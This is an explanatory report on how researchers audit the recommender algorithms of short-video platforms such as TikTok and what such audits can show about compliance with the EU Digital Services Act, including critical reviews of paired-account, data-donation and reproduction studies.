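# Auditing the recommender algorithms of video platforms: what the results can show about legal compliance

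## What do the rules require, and what is an audit of a recommender?

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the items a platform shows to a user. On short-video services such as TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels, it chooses nearly every video the user sees, because one starts when the user opens the feed and a swipe brings the next. The part of the selection that depends on who the user is or what they have done before is usually called personalisation.

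The companies keep this software private, so outsiders study it through audits. They run accounts whose behaviour they control, or collect what real people saw, and infer from the results how the software works. In the European Union, these audits now bear on legal as well as scientific questions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires platforms to explain their recommender systems, give users some control over them and deal with the harm they may cause. What would count as a breach differs greatly between these duties, and so does what an audit could prove.

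### How a short-video feed works

A large platform has too many videos to score them all for every user at every swipe. Its recommender therefore usually starts with a fast, rough filter that selects a pool of candidates, such as videos that are in the user's language, popular in their country, or similar to ones they just watched.

A model then predicts how the user would react to each candidate. In its public introduction to its recommender, TikTok calls the result a prediction score, an estimate of how likely the user is to interact with the video. The highest-scoring videos go to the For You feed, the app's main stream. If the model gives a cooking video a 30 percent chance of a reaction and a football clip 12 percent, the cooking video comes first. Real systems typically combine several predictions, such as whether the user will finish, like or share the video, using weights that outsiders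 don't know.

The recommender uses what the user does next to update its predictions. TikTok (2023) lists likes, shares, comments and follows among its signals, along with captions, sounds, hashtags and device settings. Its introduction to the system also lists the videos a user has viewed, so someone who only watches still influences their feed. The system can also use what one person watches to choose videos for another who has engaged with some of the same videos.

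All of this is the company's own description, and an audit might test whether it is accurate. There is little dispute about the feedback loop itself, which is what worries regulators. In a press release of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services Act*, the European Commission described a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, and called this potentially harmful where the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image.

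### Four kinds of duty

Article 3 of the DSA defines a recommender system as any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or to decide its order or prominence, including in search results. This is broader than the everyday meaning, so a single app can contain several recommender systems, such as one for the main feed, one for search and one for the order of comments.

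Some duties apply to all online platforms, and others only to very large online platforms, which are those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of the population) and that the Commission has designated. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram are all in this group. For questions of proof, it helps to sort the duties into disclosure, user control, prohibition and risk management, although the statute does not use these categories.

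Article 27, which Verfassungsblog (2023) describes as a baseline of transparency towards users, sets the disclosure requirements. Under Article 27(1), a platform must set out the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, in "plain and intelligible language", together with any options users have to change or influence them. Under Article 27(2), the parameters must explain why the user sees certain information, and must include at least the criteria "most significant" in determining the suggestions and the reasons for their relative importance. Neither provision requires a platform to publish its code or the numerical weights in its formula.

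A platform can fail to comply with Article 27 by leaving something out or writing it unintelligibly, which a careful reader of the terms can at least partly judge. It can also describe the system falsely, and to detect that, someone has to compare the description with the system's behaviour. That comparison requires a threshold for how large an effect must be before a criterion counts as one of the most significant. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found the law leaves such terms undefined, so platforms and their auditors develop their own interpretations and benchmarks.

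Articles 27(3) and 38 set out the duties on user control. Where a platform has several options for how it orders information, Article 27(3) requires a function that lets users choose among them and change their choice at any time. This function must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ordering happens, so a setting four menus deep would be hard to defend. Article 27 does not require a platform to create any options. Article 38 does, but only for very large platforms, which must provide at least one option "not based on profiling" for each of their recommender systems.

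The DSA takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests, behaviour, health or location. A feed of the most popular videos in a country, the same for everybody, would be a simple option without profiling. Article 38 does not prescribe a particular design or require the option to be the default.

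*User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a Dutch lawsuit that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under Articles 25, 27 and 38. (Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.) The group complained that the non-profiling option was hard to find, that the apps switched back to the profiled feed when a user reopened them or moved between sections, and that users could not make a lasting choice. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 2 October 2025, in what Fabbri calls the first judicial application of these provisions. Anyone can check complaints like these by using the apps. It is harder to check whether the alternative feed really makes no use of a profile, because this may not be visible on the screen.

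Prohibitions look simpler. Article 28(2) bars platforms from showing a user advertisements based on profiling with that user's personal data when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Article 26(3) bars platforms from showing anyone advertisements based on profiling with special categories of data, which under the GDPR include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In principle one proven instance is a breach, but failing to find one, even after many observations, does not prove that there are no breaches.

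However, the wording narrows both bans, and an auditor who ignores it will measure the wrong thing. The DSA defines an advertisement as something the platform presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it. If a manufacturer pays an influencer to praise a drink in a video, but nobody pays the platform to promote it, the video does not fit that definition. Article 28(2) also does not stop a platform from profiling a fifteen-year-old to choose ordinary, unpaid videos. Because that ban depends on the platform being aware that the user is a minor, the auditor has to show something about what the platform knew. Article 28(3) makes this harder, since it does not require platforms to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor.

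That leaves risk management, which is the broadest kind of duty and the least like a rule that one can catch somebody breaking. Article 34 requires very large platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of their services, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
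- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences each of these risks, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Article 35 then requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have identified. It lists testing and adapting the recommender as a possible measure, but a platform may choose other means if they work.

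So a platform breaches Articles 34 and 35 if it fails to look for a risk properly or to do enough about it, and a harmful pattern in its feed is not by itself a breach. The Commission's recent cases follow this logic. In February 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. Hutchinson (2026), in *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*, reported a similar preliminary finding in July about the design of Instagram and Facebook. On the November case, Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. The Commission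 complained that the company had neither analysed them properly nor set appropriate safeguards. An audit of the feed can show that the risk is real and perhaps that a safeguard isn't working, but the rest of the evidence has to come from the platform's documents.

### Who enforces the duties

Who enforces the rules depends on the size of the platform and on the article. For smaller platforms, the EU country where the company has its main establishment enforces them. For very large platforms, Article 56 gives the Commission exclusive power over the extra duties, which include Articles 34, 35, 37 and 38. The Commission and the country of establishment share power over the general duties, such as Articles 26 to 28. The country may act on these if the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. For TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, that country is Ireland. The Amsterdam case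 shows that private organisations can also take a platform to a national court.

Before the Commission can decide that a platform has broken the rules, it must send the company preliminary findings, which formally set out the suspected breach and the remedies it is considering. The company can then contest them. All three findings of 2026 were preliminary when the Commission announced them, so they show what it suspected but do not establish that any platform broke the law. A platform can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of ruling against it.

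The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year for intentionally or negligently breaking the DSA's rules. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the infringement's gravity, duration and recurrence. It can also fine a company up to 1 percent of turnover for giving investigators incorrect or misleading information, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover to force compliance with a decision.

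Other countries combine these duties differently. China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require services to tell users the basic principles and main mechanisms of their recommenders, and to offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendation off. The second duty resembles Article 38 but has no threshold of 45 million users. Services able to sway public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the state. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 focuses more on managing risk. Services must assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children, and consider how their algorithms affect exposure to such content. The Act gives users no general right to a feed without profiling. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine services up to £18 million or 10 percent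 of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Two activities called auditing

In the DSA, "audit" refers primarily to a yearly examination under Article 37. Very large platforms must pay an outside organisation to assess whether they comply with their duties under the Act, and must give it access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The report gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has one month to explain how it will make them or justify not doing so.

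The firms that do this work come from accountancy and professional services, and their method is the assurance audit. According to Solarova and colleagues, the first round of reports, published in late 2024, followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information. It offers the auditor five ways to collect evidence:

- inspecting documents, system settings or samples of code
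- observing a procedure while staff carry it out
- questioning people who know the system
- obtaining confirmation from third parties
- performing a procedure again independently to see whether it works as documented

All five are used to check whether a company has suitable controls and whether they work when examined. This makes sense for a ledger or an approval procedure, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today. A recommender's output changes with every user's behaviour, and Solarova and colleagues argue that assurance methods designed for fairly static systems are poorly suited to recommenders.

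Their alternative is the algorithmic audit, in which auditors control or record the system's inputs and analyse its outputs. They advocate this method, and their comparison slightly favours it. An assurance auditor with access to the premises can see internal documents that no outsider's experiment will reach. The two approaches could be combined, since a recital of the DSA (one of the explanatory passages before the articles) allows Article 37 auditors to draw on other objective sources, including studies by independent researchers. But an algorithmic audit by a university group has no special standing under Article 37, and a regulator, a court or an assurance auditor may find it more or less convincing as evidence.

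Algorithmic auditors often use sock-puppet accounts, which are usually automated and imitate a user with chosen traits and habits, such as a 16-year-old in Germany who lingers on fitness videos. The auditors record each account's feed and compare it with that of a control account that differs only in the factor they want to study. This lets them test whether that factor changes the feed, which they could not establish by watching ordinary users. However, the imitation is not fully realistic. Few real teenagers watch every fitness video to the end and skip everything else, as a script might, and a platform may recognise the account as a bot.

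In data donation, real users request their own history from the platform, as data protection law entitles them to do, and pass it to researchers. The histories can cover months of genuine use. But the researchers do not control the conditions of that use, so they cannot easily tell whether a feed filled up with fitness videos because the system promoted them or because the user kept looking for them. People who volunteer their data may also differ from those who don't.

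Under Article 40, regulators can require a very large platform to hand over internal data and explain how its recommender works, and researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain data to study systemic risk. For some questions, this data has no good substitute. For example, two feeds may look equally impersonal from outside even if only one is produced without the user's profile. The most direct way to tell them apart is to check the records of what the ranking model received as input.

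## How is personalisation in a video feed measured?

Auditors who cannot see those records must rely on the feed, which does not identify the videos that the system chose because of who is watching. A difference between two feeds is not enough to show personalisation, because two people can open TikTok on the same morning and see few videos in common even if the system has no information about either of them. The system picks partly at random from an enormous supply. To detect personalisation, researchers have mostly compared a feed with either the feed of a second account that behaved differently in one respect or the same user's earlier behaviour.

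Two early studies of TikTok show how these comparisons work. They use data from between 2020 and early 2023. TikTok has changed since, so their percentages describe the platform as it was then, but auditors still use their methods.

### Paired accounts and the noise floor

TikTok researchers borrowed the paired-account design from work on search engines. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) examined whether Google and Bing gave different people different results for the same query. They recognised that results could differ for reasons unrelated to the person. The company might update its index between two searches, its data centres might be slightly out of sync, or it might be testing a change on some of its users (an A/B test).

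Researchers studying Google search reduced noise, meaning differences not caused by personalisation, by running searches at the same moment, from neighbouring internet addresses and through the same data centre. To measure the noise that remained, they added an account identical to one of the others. Any difference between the results of these two accounts had to be noise, so they called this level the noise floor and counted only differences above it as personalisation. By that standard, personalisation changed an average of 11.7 percent of the Google results of 200 volunteers.

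For a video feed, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Create two new accounts with the same country, language and device settings, and start them at the same time.
2. Let the tested account do one extra thing, such as following creators, while the control account only scrolls.
3. Record every video that each account receives over several sessions, and measure how far the two feeds differ.
4. Repeat this with pairs in which neither account does anything extra. The difference between their feeds is the noise floor.
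5. Attribute to the extra action only the difference that exceeds the noise floor.

A common measure for step 3 is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no items in common.

Suppose auditors want to know whether watching cooking videos to the end changes a feed. On a test account, they watch cooking videos to the end and leave all other videos after five seconds. On a control account, they leave every video after five seconds. A week later, they record 100 videos from each feed and find 20 in both, so the feeds differ by 80 percent. (The Jaccard index is 20 divided by 180, or 0.11.) Two control accounts share only 30 videos, a difference of 70 percent. The auditors can therefore attribute at most 10 percentage points of the difference to watching cooking videos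 to the end.

Even those 10 points may mean little. If the feeds of other identical pairs differ by 62 to 78 percent, a single tested pair at 80 percent is barely outside that range, and the auditors need more pairs. Recording more videos from the same two accounts would not solve this, because one early chance event can change an account's whole feed. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, gathered data from at least eight identical, synchronised runs for each setting they tested, partly so that an A/B test on one account could not determine the result.

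### What moved TikTok's feed in 2021

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, applied this design to the For You feed between late June and mid-August 2021. Their bots used TikTok's website, and each account had its own phone number and internet address. The two accounts in a pair ran side by side on one computer. Most pairs completed about 20 sessions, two a day, and scrolled through three (sometimes five) batches of about 30 posts per session. The researchers completed 39 such scenarios, covering about 30,000 different posts.

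In 11 of the scenarios, both accounts only scrolled. On average, about 70 percent of the posts differed between these identical accounts in scenarios with three batches, and 66 percent in those with five. By comparison, when Hannák and colleagues ran the same Google searches from two matching browsers, the average Jaccard index was 0.998, meaning the results were almost identical. Even small effects are visible when the noise floor is that close to zero, but a noise floor of 70 percent leaves only 30 percentage points in which any effect could show up.

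Boeker and Urman looked mainly at whether the difference between two feeds grew from session to session, and whether it grew faster than the difference between the feeds of identical accounts. They fitted a straight line to each scenario's results and averaged the slopes. The table gives some of these averages, in percentage points per session.

| What the tested account did | Growth in differing posts, all scenarios | Growth in differing posts, three-batch scenarios | Growth in differing hashtags, all scenarios |
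|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra (noise floor) | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Followed creators | 1.59 | 2.03 | 1.46 |
| Watched some videos longer | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Liked some videos | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Following creators clearly had the strongest effect. In their results and conclusion, Boeker and Urman rank watch time second, marginally ahead of liking, but their abstract puts liking second. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) repeats the abstract's order. Watch time leads for posts across all scenarios, but liking leads in the three-batch scenarios, and on hashtags liking did no better than doing nothing. It seems safest to treat watch time and liking as too close to rank.

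The ranking also depends on how much of each action the bots performed. In the scenarios that tested following, the account followed one random creator every second session. Other bots liked posts or varied their watch time on quite different schedules. There is no standard way to equate a follow with a number of likes, so the experiment compares only the amounts the researchers chose. Following ranked first even though the bots did it rarely, which probably makes that result more convincing, but the choice of amounts is another reason not to rely on the order of liking and watch time.

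The choice of videos to like or watch also made a difference. Some bots chose at random, while others had a persona defined by a list of hashtags, such as football, food, gaming and cats, and reacted to any video that carried one of them. Feeds diverged faster when bots watched videos matching their persona for longer than when they watched random videos for longer. That makes sense if the system responds to a pattern of interests, since random choices contain none. But the hashtags were so popular that control accounts saw many of the same videos, which may have hidden part of the effect.

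Some results were harder to explain. The feed of an account that watched ten random posts for a quarter of their length diverged from its control faster than the feed of one that watched ten posts for three quarters (0.85 against 0.56 points per session). Yet a comparison of hashtags within each feed showed that posts were becoming alike more quickly for the account that watched longer. A feed can diverge from its control without becoming more focused on any one subject, so a larger difference is not always better evidence that the system has detected an interest.

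The difference between the feeds also dropped sharply at times, usually around the weekend. Boeker and Urman presumed that TikTok was releasing software updates, and smoothed out the drops by averaging the values on either side. Their explanation may be right, but nobody outside the company could check it, and a different assumption would have produced somewhat different slopes.

### Counting topics instead of videos

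Suppose that in the invented example 40 of the tested account's 100 videos are about cooking, compared with 9 of the control account's, and that two identical accounts get 8 and 10. The gap between the tested and control accounts is then 31 videos, against a noise floor of about 2. Identical accounts may get different cooking videos but about the same number of them, so counting by topic removes much of the randomness that dominates a comparison of individual videos.

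Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured personalisation in TikTok's mobile app in this way. They used a test account to search for cooking videos and watch 25 of the results. They then went through 200 videos on the account's For You feed, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking made up 44.5 percent of that feed, against 8.5 percent for a baseline account that skipped everything. For sports betting, a much rarer subject, the figures were 44.5 and 1.5 percent. Differences this large are unlikely to be noise, but they show the combined effect of searching and watching, because the baseline account did neither.

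Most paired designs start with new accounts, but an action may affect a feed with a long history quite differently. Kaplan and colleagues also addressed this weakness. They found a way to copy one account's viewing history to several fresh accounts, which they call cloning. The clones start from a shared past, and each can then do something different. To check the method, they compared the next 200 videos waiting for an account that had been watching cooking videos, for four clones of it and for three accounts with no history. The clones' shares of cooking videos were statistically indistinguishable from the original's and far above those of the accounts with no history.

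Before topics can be counted, a person or a program has to decide what each video is about. Boeker and Urman relied on hashtags, but many videos have none, and creators sometimes use coded ones to get past moderation. Kaplan and colleagues used a language model to identify topics from the description, hashtags and other text attached to each video. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a similar approach that adds a transcript of the speech and labels each video's stance as well as its topic.

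Kaplan and colleagues checked their model against the majority view of four of the paper's authors. When the model classified a video as a cooking video, the majority agreed about 97 percent of the time, but the model missed about a fifth of the videos that the majority had identified as cooking videos. The true share of cooking videos was therefore probably higher than 44.5 percent. The four authors saw only the text given to the model, not the videos. The test therefore shows that the model classifies descriptions much as people do, but it doesn't measure how often a description misrepresents the video.

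### Histories from real users

To learn which videos ordinary people are shown, researchers can use data donation, in which users share their own data from a platform. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) built a system for this, described in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*. Participants loaded their TikTok data file into the researchers' website, where software removed direct messages, contact details and other identifying information before anything left their device. They then chose what to share besides their viewing history, which was compulsory and earned them 5 dollars. Most other fields, such as likes or searches, earned a dollar each.

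In early 2022, 347 people donated histories containing 9.2 million video views, the oldest from July 2020. The researchers had aimed their Facebook advertisements at adults in the United States, but 52 percent of the participants were in Africa, perhaps because the payment was worth more there. Ninety-one percent were 34 or younger. The payment also attracted people who tried to donate the same history twice under different email addresses, and the researchers caught 31 such attempts by checking how much the histories overlapped.

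The files also contained no likes from any participant for one two-month period, and the researchers could not retrieve details of about 17 percent of the videos because they had been deleted or the accounts had been made private. If harmful videos are more likely to disappear, which seems plausible, a study based on old histories will undercount them.

TikTok's file records when a user started each video but not when they stopped. Zannettou and colleagues used the time until the next video as the viewing time, and treated any gap of more than 105 seconds as a break. Somebody who puts down their phone for a minute during a 20-second clip therefore seems to have watched it three times. The viewing history also contains only links and times, so it does not show whether the user reached a video through the For You feed, a search or a creator's page.

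### Exploiting known interests or exploring new ones

Vombatkere and colleagues used these histories to estimate how much of a feed is personalised. Recommender systems typically balance exploiting what they have learned about a user, by showing more of the same, against exploring, by showing something else to see whether the user likes it. The researchers labelled each video in a history as exploitation if they could connect it to the user's earlier behaviour, and as exploration if they could not.

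They made the connections with two kinds of test, which they call features. A local feature looks back over a limited window, in this study the previous 50 videos. One local feature, for example, is whether a video shares a hashtag with any of those 50 that the user liked. A global feature looks back over everything the user has seen. The final set had seven features, and a video counted as exploiting if it met any of these conditions:

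- it has the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos
- it has the same creator as one of those 50 that the user liked
- it has the same creator as one of those 50 that the user watched to the end
- it shares a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user liked
- it shares a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user watched to the end
- it shares a hashtag with any earlier video that the user saved as a favourite
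- it has a link to an account that the user follows

All other videos counted as exploring. The first condition already covers the second and third, so in practice there are five separate conditions. The last one is unclear, because the paper describes it in one place as the user having followed the video's creator and in another as the video sharing a hashtag with an earlier video from a followed creator. Many more videos would meet the second definition.

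Before using the hashtags, the researchers removed tags like #fyp and #viral, which creators attach to almost anything, hoping to reach more people. They also grouped tags with closely related meanings, such as those that Justin Bieber fans use.

The study used the labels to calculate an exploit fraction for each point in a user's feed. This is N/W, where N is the number of the previous W videos that carry the exploit label. The study also gave each video a personalisation score, which is meant to show how specific its label is to one user. The score is 1 − k/m, where m is the total number of users and k is the number of other users' histories in which the video would receive the same label if it were placed at the same position.

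To apply this method to the invented example, suppose a real person with the tastes of the scripted cooking account donates her history along with 199 other people, and the auditors look at her 400th video. Of the 50 videos before it, 27 carry the exploit label, so her exploit fraction at that point is 27/50, or 0.54. The 400th video is a pasta recipe that shares a hashtag with one she liked ten minutes earlier. If it were placed in the other histories, it would count as exploiting in 30 of them, so its score is 1 − 30/200, or 0.85.

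Her 401st video shows a goal from last night's cup final. It shares a hashtag with a football clip that she watched to the end, so it too counts as exploiting. But football is being shown to much of the country that evening, and the video would carry the same label in 120 of the other histories, so its score is only 0.40. The auditors have no good reason to think it matched her history by more than chance, yet it adds as much to her exploit fraction as the recipe does.

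Vombatkere and colleagues estimated how often such accidents happen by shuffling the real histories, swapping the videos at each position between users. This keeps a realistic mixture of videos in each feed but breaks the link to one person's tastes. They also ran five bots, each of which watched 1,000 videos on TikTok's website between late December 2022 and mid-January 2023. One bot skipped every video, one watched every video to the end, and one did each half the time. The other two also liked videos and followed creators at random.

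For the real users, the researchers analysed only the first 1,000 videos of each history and excluded people who had seen fewer, which left 220 of the 347 histories. The average exploit fraction was 50 percent or slightly more at most of the 1,000 positions, compared with 31 percent for the bots and 20 percent for the shuffled feeds. Allowing for the 20 percent that arises by chance, they concluded that TikTok exploited users' interests in 30 to 50 percent of these videos.

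The lower figure probably subtracts too much, since chance can only mislabel videos that are not personalised. Suppose the method identifies every personalised video but also mislabels 20 percent of the rest as personalised. If p is the true share of personalised videos, then 0.5 = p + 0.2(1 − p), so p = 0.375. But the method does not identify every personalised video. According to TikTok's description, the system can recommend a video because people with similar habits watched it, and such a video may share no hashtag or creator with anything in the user's history. It would be labelled "explore" even though the system chose it for that user, because the label means only that the researchers found no connection.

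The range also applies to new users. According to Zannettou and colleagues, the median participant watched about 90 videos a day, a rate at which it takes about eleven days to watch 1,000. The exploit fraction hardly changed after the first hundred videos, but that is weak evidence about someone who has used the app for two years.

The comparison with bots is weaker than it looks. A bot that skips everything and never likes, saves or follows cannot meet the conditions that depend on those actions, so its videos can count as exploiting only if a creator appears twice within the window. The gap between 31 and 50 percent may therefore partly reflect how little the bots did, even if TikTok personalised their feeds as much as it could.

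Vombatkere and colleagues' conclusion about the causes of personalisation has a similar problem. They compared 40 users with high exploit fractions and 40 with low ones. The first group liked 14 percent of their videos, against 3 percent in the second, and 30 percent of their videos came from creators they followed, against 2 percent. Watch time differed less. They concluded that liking and following are the main drivers of personalisation, and saw this as confirming Boeker and Urman's findings. But their method uses likes and follows, among other things, to label videos as exploit. People who like many videos give the method more chances to find a match, so they would tend to have higher exploit fractions even if TikTok ignored their likes. Boeker and Urman's experiment avoids this problem because they had bots carry out the actions and then compared the feeds.

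The personalisation scores are better evidence that the labels reflect personalisation. Videos labelled as exploiting had an average score of 0.83, so a typical one of these videos would have kept its label in only about one in six other histories. This makes it unlikely that the exploit labels mostly reflect videos that would match anyone. However, the scores do not prove why TikTok showed a video. The researchers cannot see the cause, so they use a shared hashtag as a proxy for it. A recipe might reach a pasta lover because it is popular in her town, or because she is awake at an hour when cooking videos do well.

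### Scripts and people

Only an experiment with scripted accounts can rule out explanations like these, but scripted accounts behave in less varied ways than real users. The donors searched, shared, commented and lost interest, and had done so for months. Boeker and Urman's bots used a list of hashtags, and those of Vombatkere and colleagues chose at random. If TikTok reacts strongly to a combination of habits that no script includes, a bot study will miss it. An effect measured on a bot with very narrow interests may also be larger than any real user would experience.

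Some bots are deliberately unrealistic. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) used software that learned by trial and error which actions push TikTok's feed towards a chosen subject. It obtained twice as much negative content about mental health as in a controlled comparison. This result gives an idea of how far the feed can be pushed, but does not show what the average teenager sees.

An audit can combine real viewing histories with bots. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had bots replay the viewing histories of a large panel of people in the United States. In each experiment, four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then continued with the videos that the person had really watched next, while the other three followed a mechanical rule, such as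 always taking the top recommendation. The difference between what the first bot and the other three watched estimates what the person's own choices added to what the recommender offered. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real user had watched.

Neither a donated history nor an invented persona alone could have shown this. Researchers still need to repeat the measurement, because two bots with identical histories do not get identical recommendations.

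An audit's results can become outdated however realistic or controlled the audit is. Boeker and Urman warned in their paper that their findings might hold only for a short time. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in early 2025 for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* and found that watch time had overtaken following accounts as the strongest influence on personalisation.

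## How far can these measurements be repeated and trusted?

Mosnar and colleagues got a different result from the earlier studies, possibly because TikTok had changed its recommender, the supply of videos had changed, or the new experiment measured something else. It helps to ask separately whether researchers get the same result when they repeat an experiment within weeks, whether it still holds months or years later, and whether it applies to people as well as bots, because a result can pass one of these tests and fail another.

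### The 2025 reproduction

Mosnar and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava wanted to repeat the experiments of Boeker and Urman and of Vombatkere and colleagues as faithfully as they could, but they could not simply run them again. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link that Vombatkere and colleagues gave for theirs did not work. The papers and code also left some details unclear, such as how long a bot watched each video in some scenarios. One scenario depended on a sports event that was long over. In others, the bots had watched videos of interest for a shorter time than the rest, which may have given TikTok the opposite signal from the one the researchers intended.

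The team rewrote the code, updated the hashtags and corrected these problems, which took about nine person-months over five months. They then collected data through TikTok's website in January and February 2025. In each scenario a tested account and a control account ran at the same time, and each was meant to complete four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. There were 17 scenarios, of five kinds:

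- both accounts did exactly the same, to measure noise
- the tested account appeared to be in Germany, France, Romania or Ukraine, and the control account in the United States
- the tested account watched some videos for longer, choosing them at random or by hashtag
- the tested account liked some videos, choosing them at random, by hashtag or by creator
- the tested account followed five or ten random creators per session

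The researchers compared two feeds by pairing each video in one with each video in the other and calculating the Jaccard index of each pair's hashtags. The average was 10 percent between the feeds of the two identical accounts and about 20 percent between videos within a single account's feed, so the feeds had diverged even though the accounts had behaved alike.

Mosnar and colleagues compare their figure of 10 percent with the 35 percent in Boeker and Urman's study, and conclude that TikTok's recommendations had become much more diverse. They may be right, but their 10 percent measures overlap in hashtags, while the 35 percent appears to be the share of identical posts in two feeds. Elsewhere they report 25 to 38 percent for control accounts that also behaved alike. It is hard to say how much of the apparent change is real.

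### How the metric changed the ranking

One of the team's metrics was popularity, measured as the average number of plays per video. Earlier research had suggested that TikTok shows new users popular videos first and moves to niche ones as it learns their tastes, so a larger fall in popularity should mean stronger personalisation. The table shows the change from the first 125 videos to the last 125.

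| What the tested account did | Control account | Tested account |
|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −18% | −67% |
| Liked by hashtag or creator | −66% | −64% |
| Watched random videos for longer | −38% | −2% |
| Watched videos of interest for longer | −64% | −70% |

The metric seems too noisy to rank any of the effects. The control accounts in the first two rows had the same instructions, but their figures differ by 48 points, which is about as large as the supposed effect of random likes and follows. The figures are therefore probably not good evidence that random likes and follows had by far the largest effect, or that watching random videos for longer made the feed less personal.

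The researchers also used a looser hashtag comparison, which treats two videos as fully similar if they share a hashtag or if a hashtag on one contains a hashtag on the other. This correctly connects #cat with #cutecat, but it would also connect #cat with #education. By this measure, the feeds of the tested and control accounts grew less alike only when the tested account watched some videos for longer. Similarity fell by 2.1 percent when the tested account chose those videos at random and by 1.4 percent when it chose them by hashtag. Similarity rose by 1.5 percent when the tested account followed other accounts and by 9.1 percent when it liked videos at random.

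This is the main basis for the conclusion that watching had become the strongest influence. Mosnar and colleagues ranked following second because the feeds of accounts that followed creators had moved away from where they started. They found that liking had an effect only when the likes reflected an interest. However, a change of one or two percent, measured on one or two pairs of accounts per scenario, is weak evidence for a ranking. On the stricter hashtag measure, similarity between control accounts with the same set-up ranged from 2 to 28 percent.

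The results from varying how long the bots watched are more convincing. Watching videos of interest for less than their full length had little effect on how many more of them appeared. Watching them twice had slightly more effect, and watching them four times had a strong effect. An effect that grows with watch time is less likely to be chance. This result also contradicts the earlier finding that watching beyond 75 percent of a video added little. But it shows only that watch time matters, not whether following matters more.

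The measured effect of location also depended on the metric, and was much larger with the strict hashtag measure than with the loose one. With the strict measure, feeds in different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. With the loose one, similarity was about 65 percent across countries and 80 to 90 percent within the United States.

### What TikTok had recorded

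After the experiment, Mosnar and colleagues used the GDPR's right of access to request the data that TikTok held on their bots, and compared it with what the bots had done. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, whereas likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. The cause therefore seems to be the website rather than a measure against bots.

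A missing entry does not prove that the recommender ignored the action, because TikTok's files can be incomplete, as the gap in Zannettou and colleagues' donated histories showed. But if the recommender did ignore these likes and follows, the comparison between watching and following tested only watching. Boeker and Urman also used the website and found that following had a clear effect there in 2021. The website may have since changed how it passes on follows, rather than the recommender changing how much weight it gives them.

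So the finding that watching videos now influences recommendations more than following accounts is uncertain even for the website, and more so for the app. The check is still valuable, and it takes little work compared with the rest of an audit. Without it, the team would have had no reason to doubt that TikTok had registered every click.

### Repeating an experiment within weeks

Researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a recommender exactly. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) explains that the system responds to past activity and to what other users are doing, both of which have changed by the second attempt. Researchers can only test whether similar accounts get similar results.

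Mosnar and colleagues repeated four of their scenarios with new accounts and found no significant differences. This is reassuring, but two runs can reveal only large differences. Kaplan and colleagues did 15 runs in the mobile app, five for each of three topics, to compare accounts that skipped a topic's videos with accounts that marked them "Not interested". Marking the videos worked better for rejecting the topic in ten runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five. A team that did only one run would have had a one in three chance of missing the pattern.

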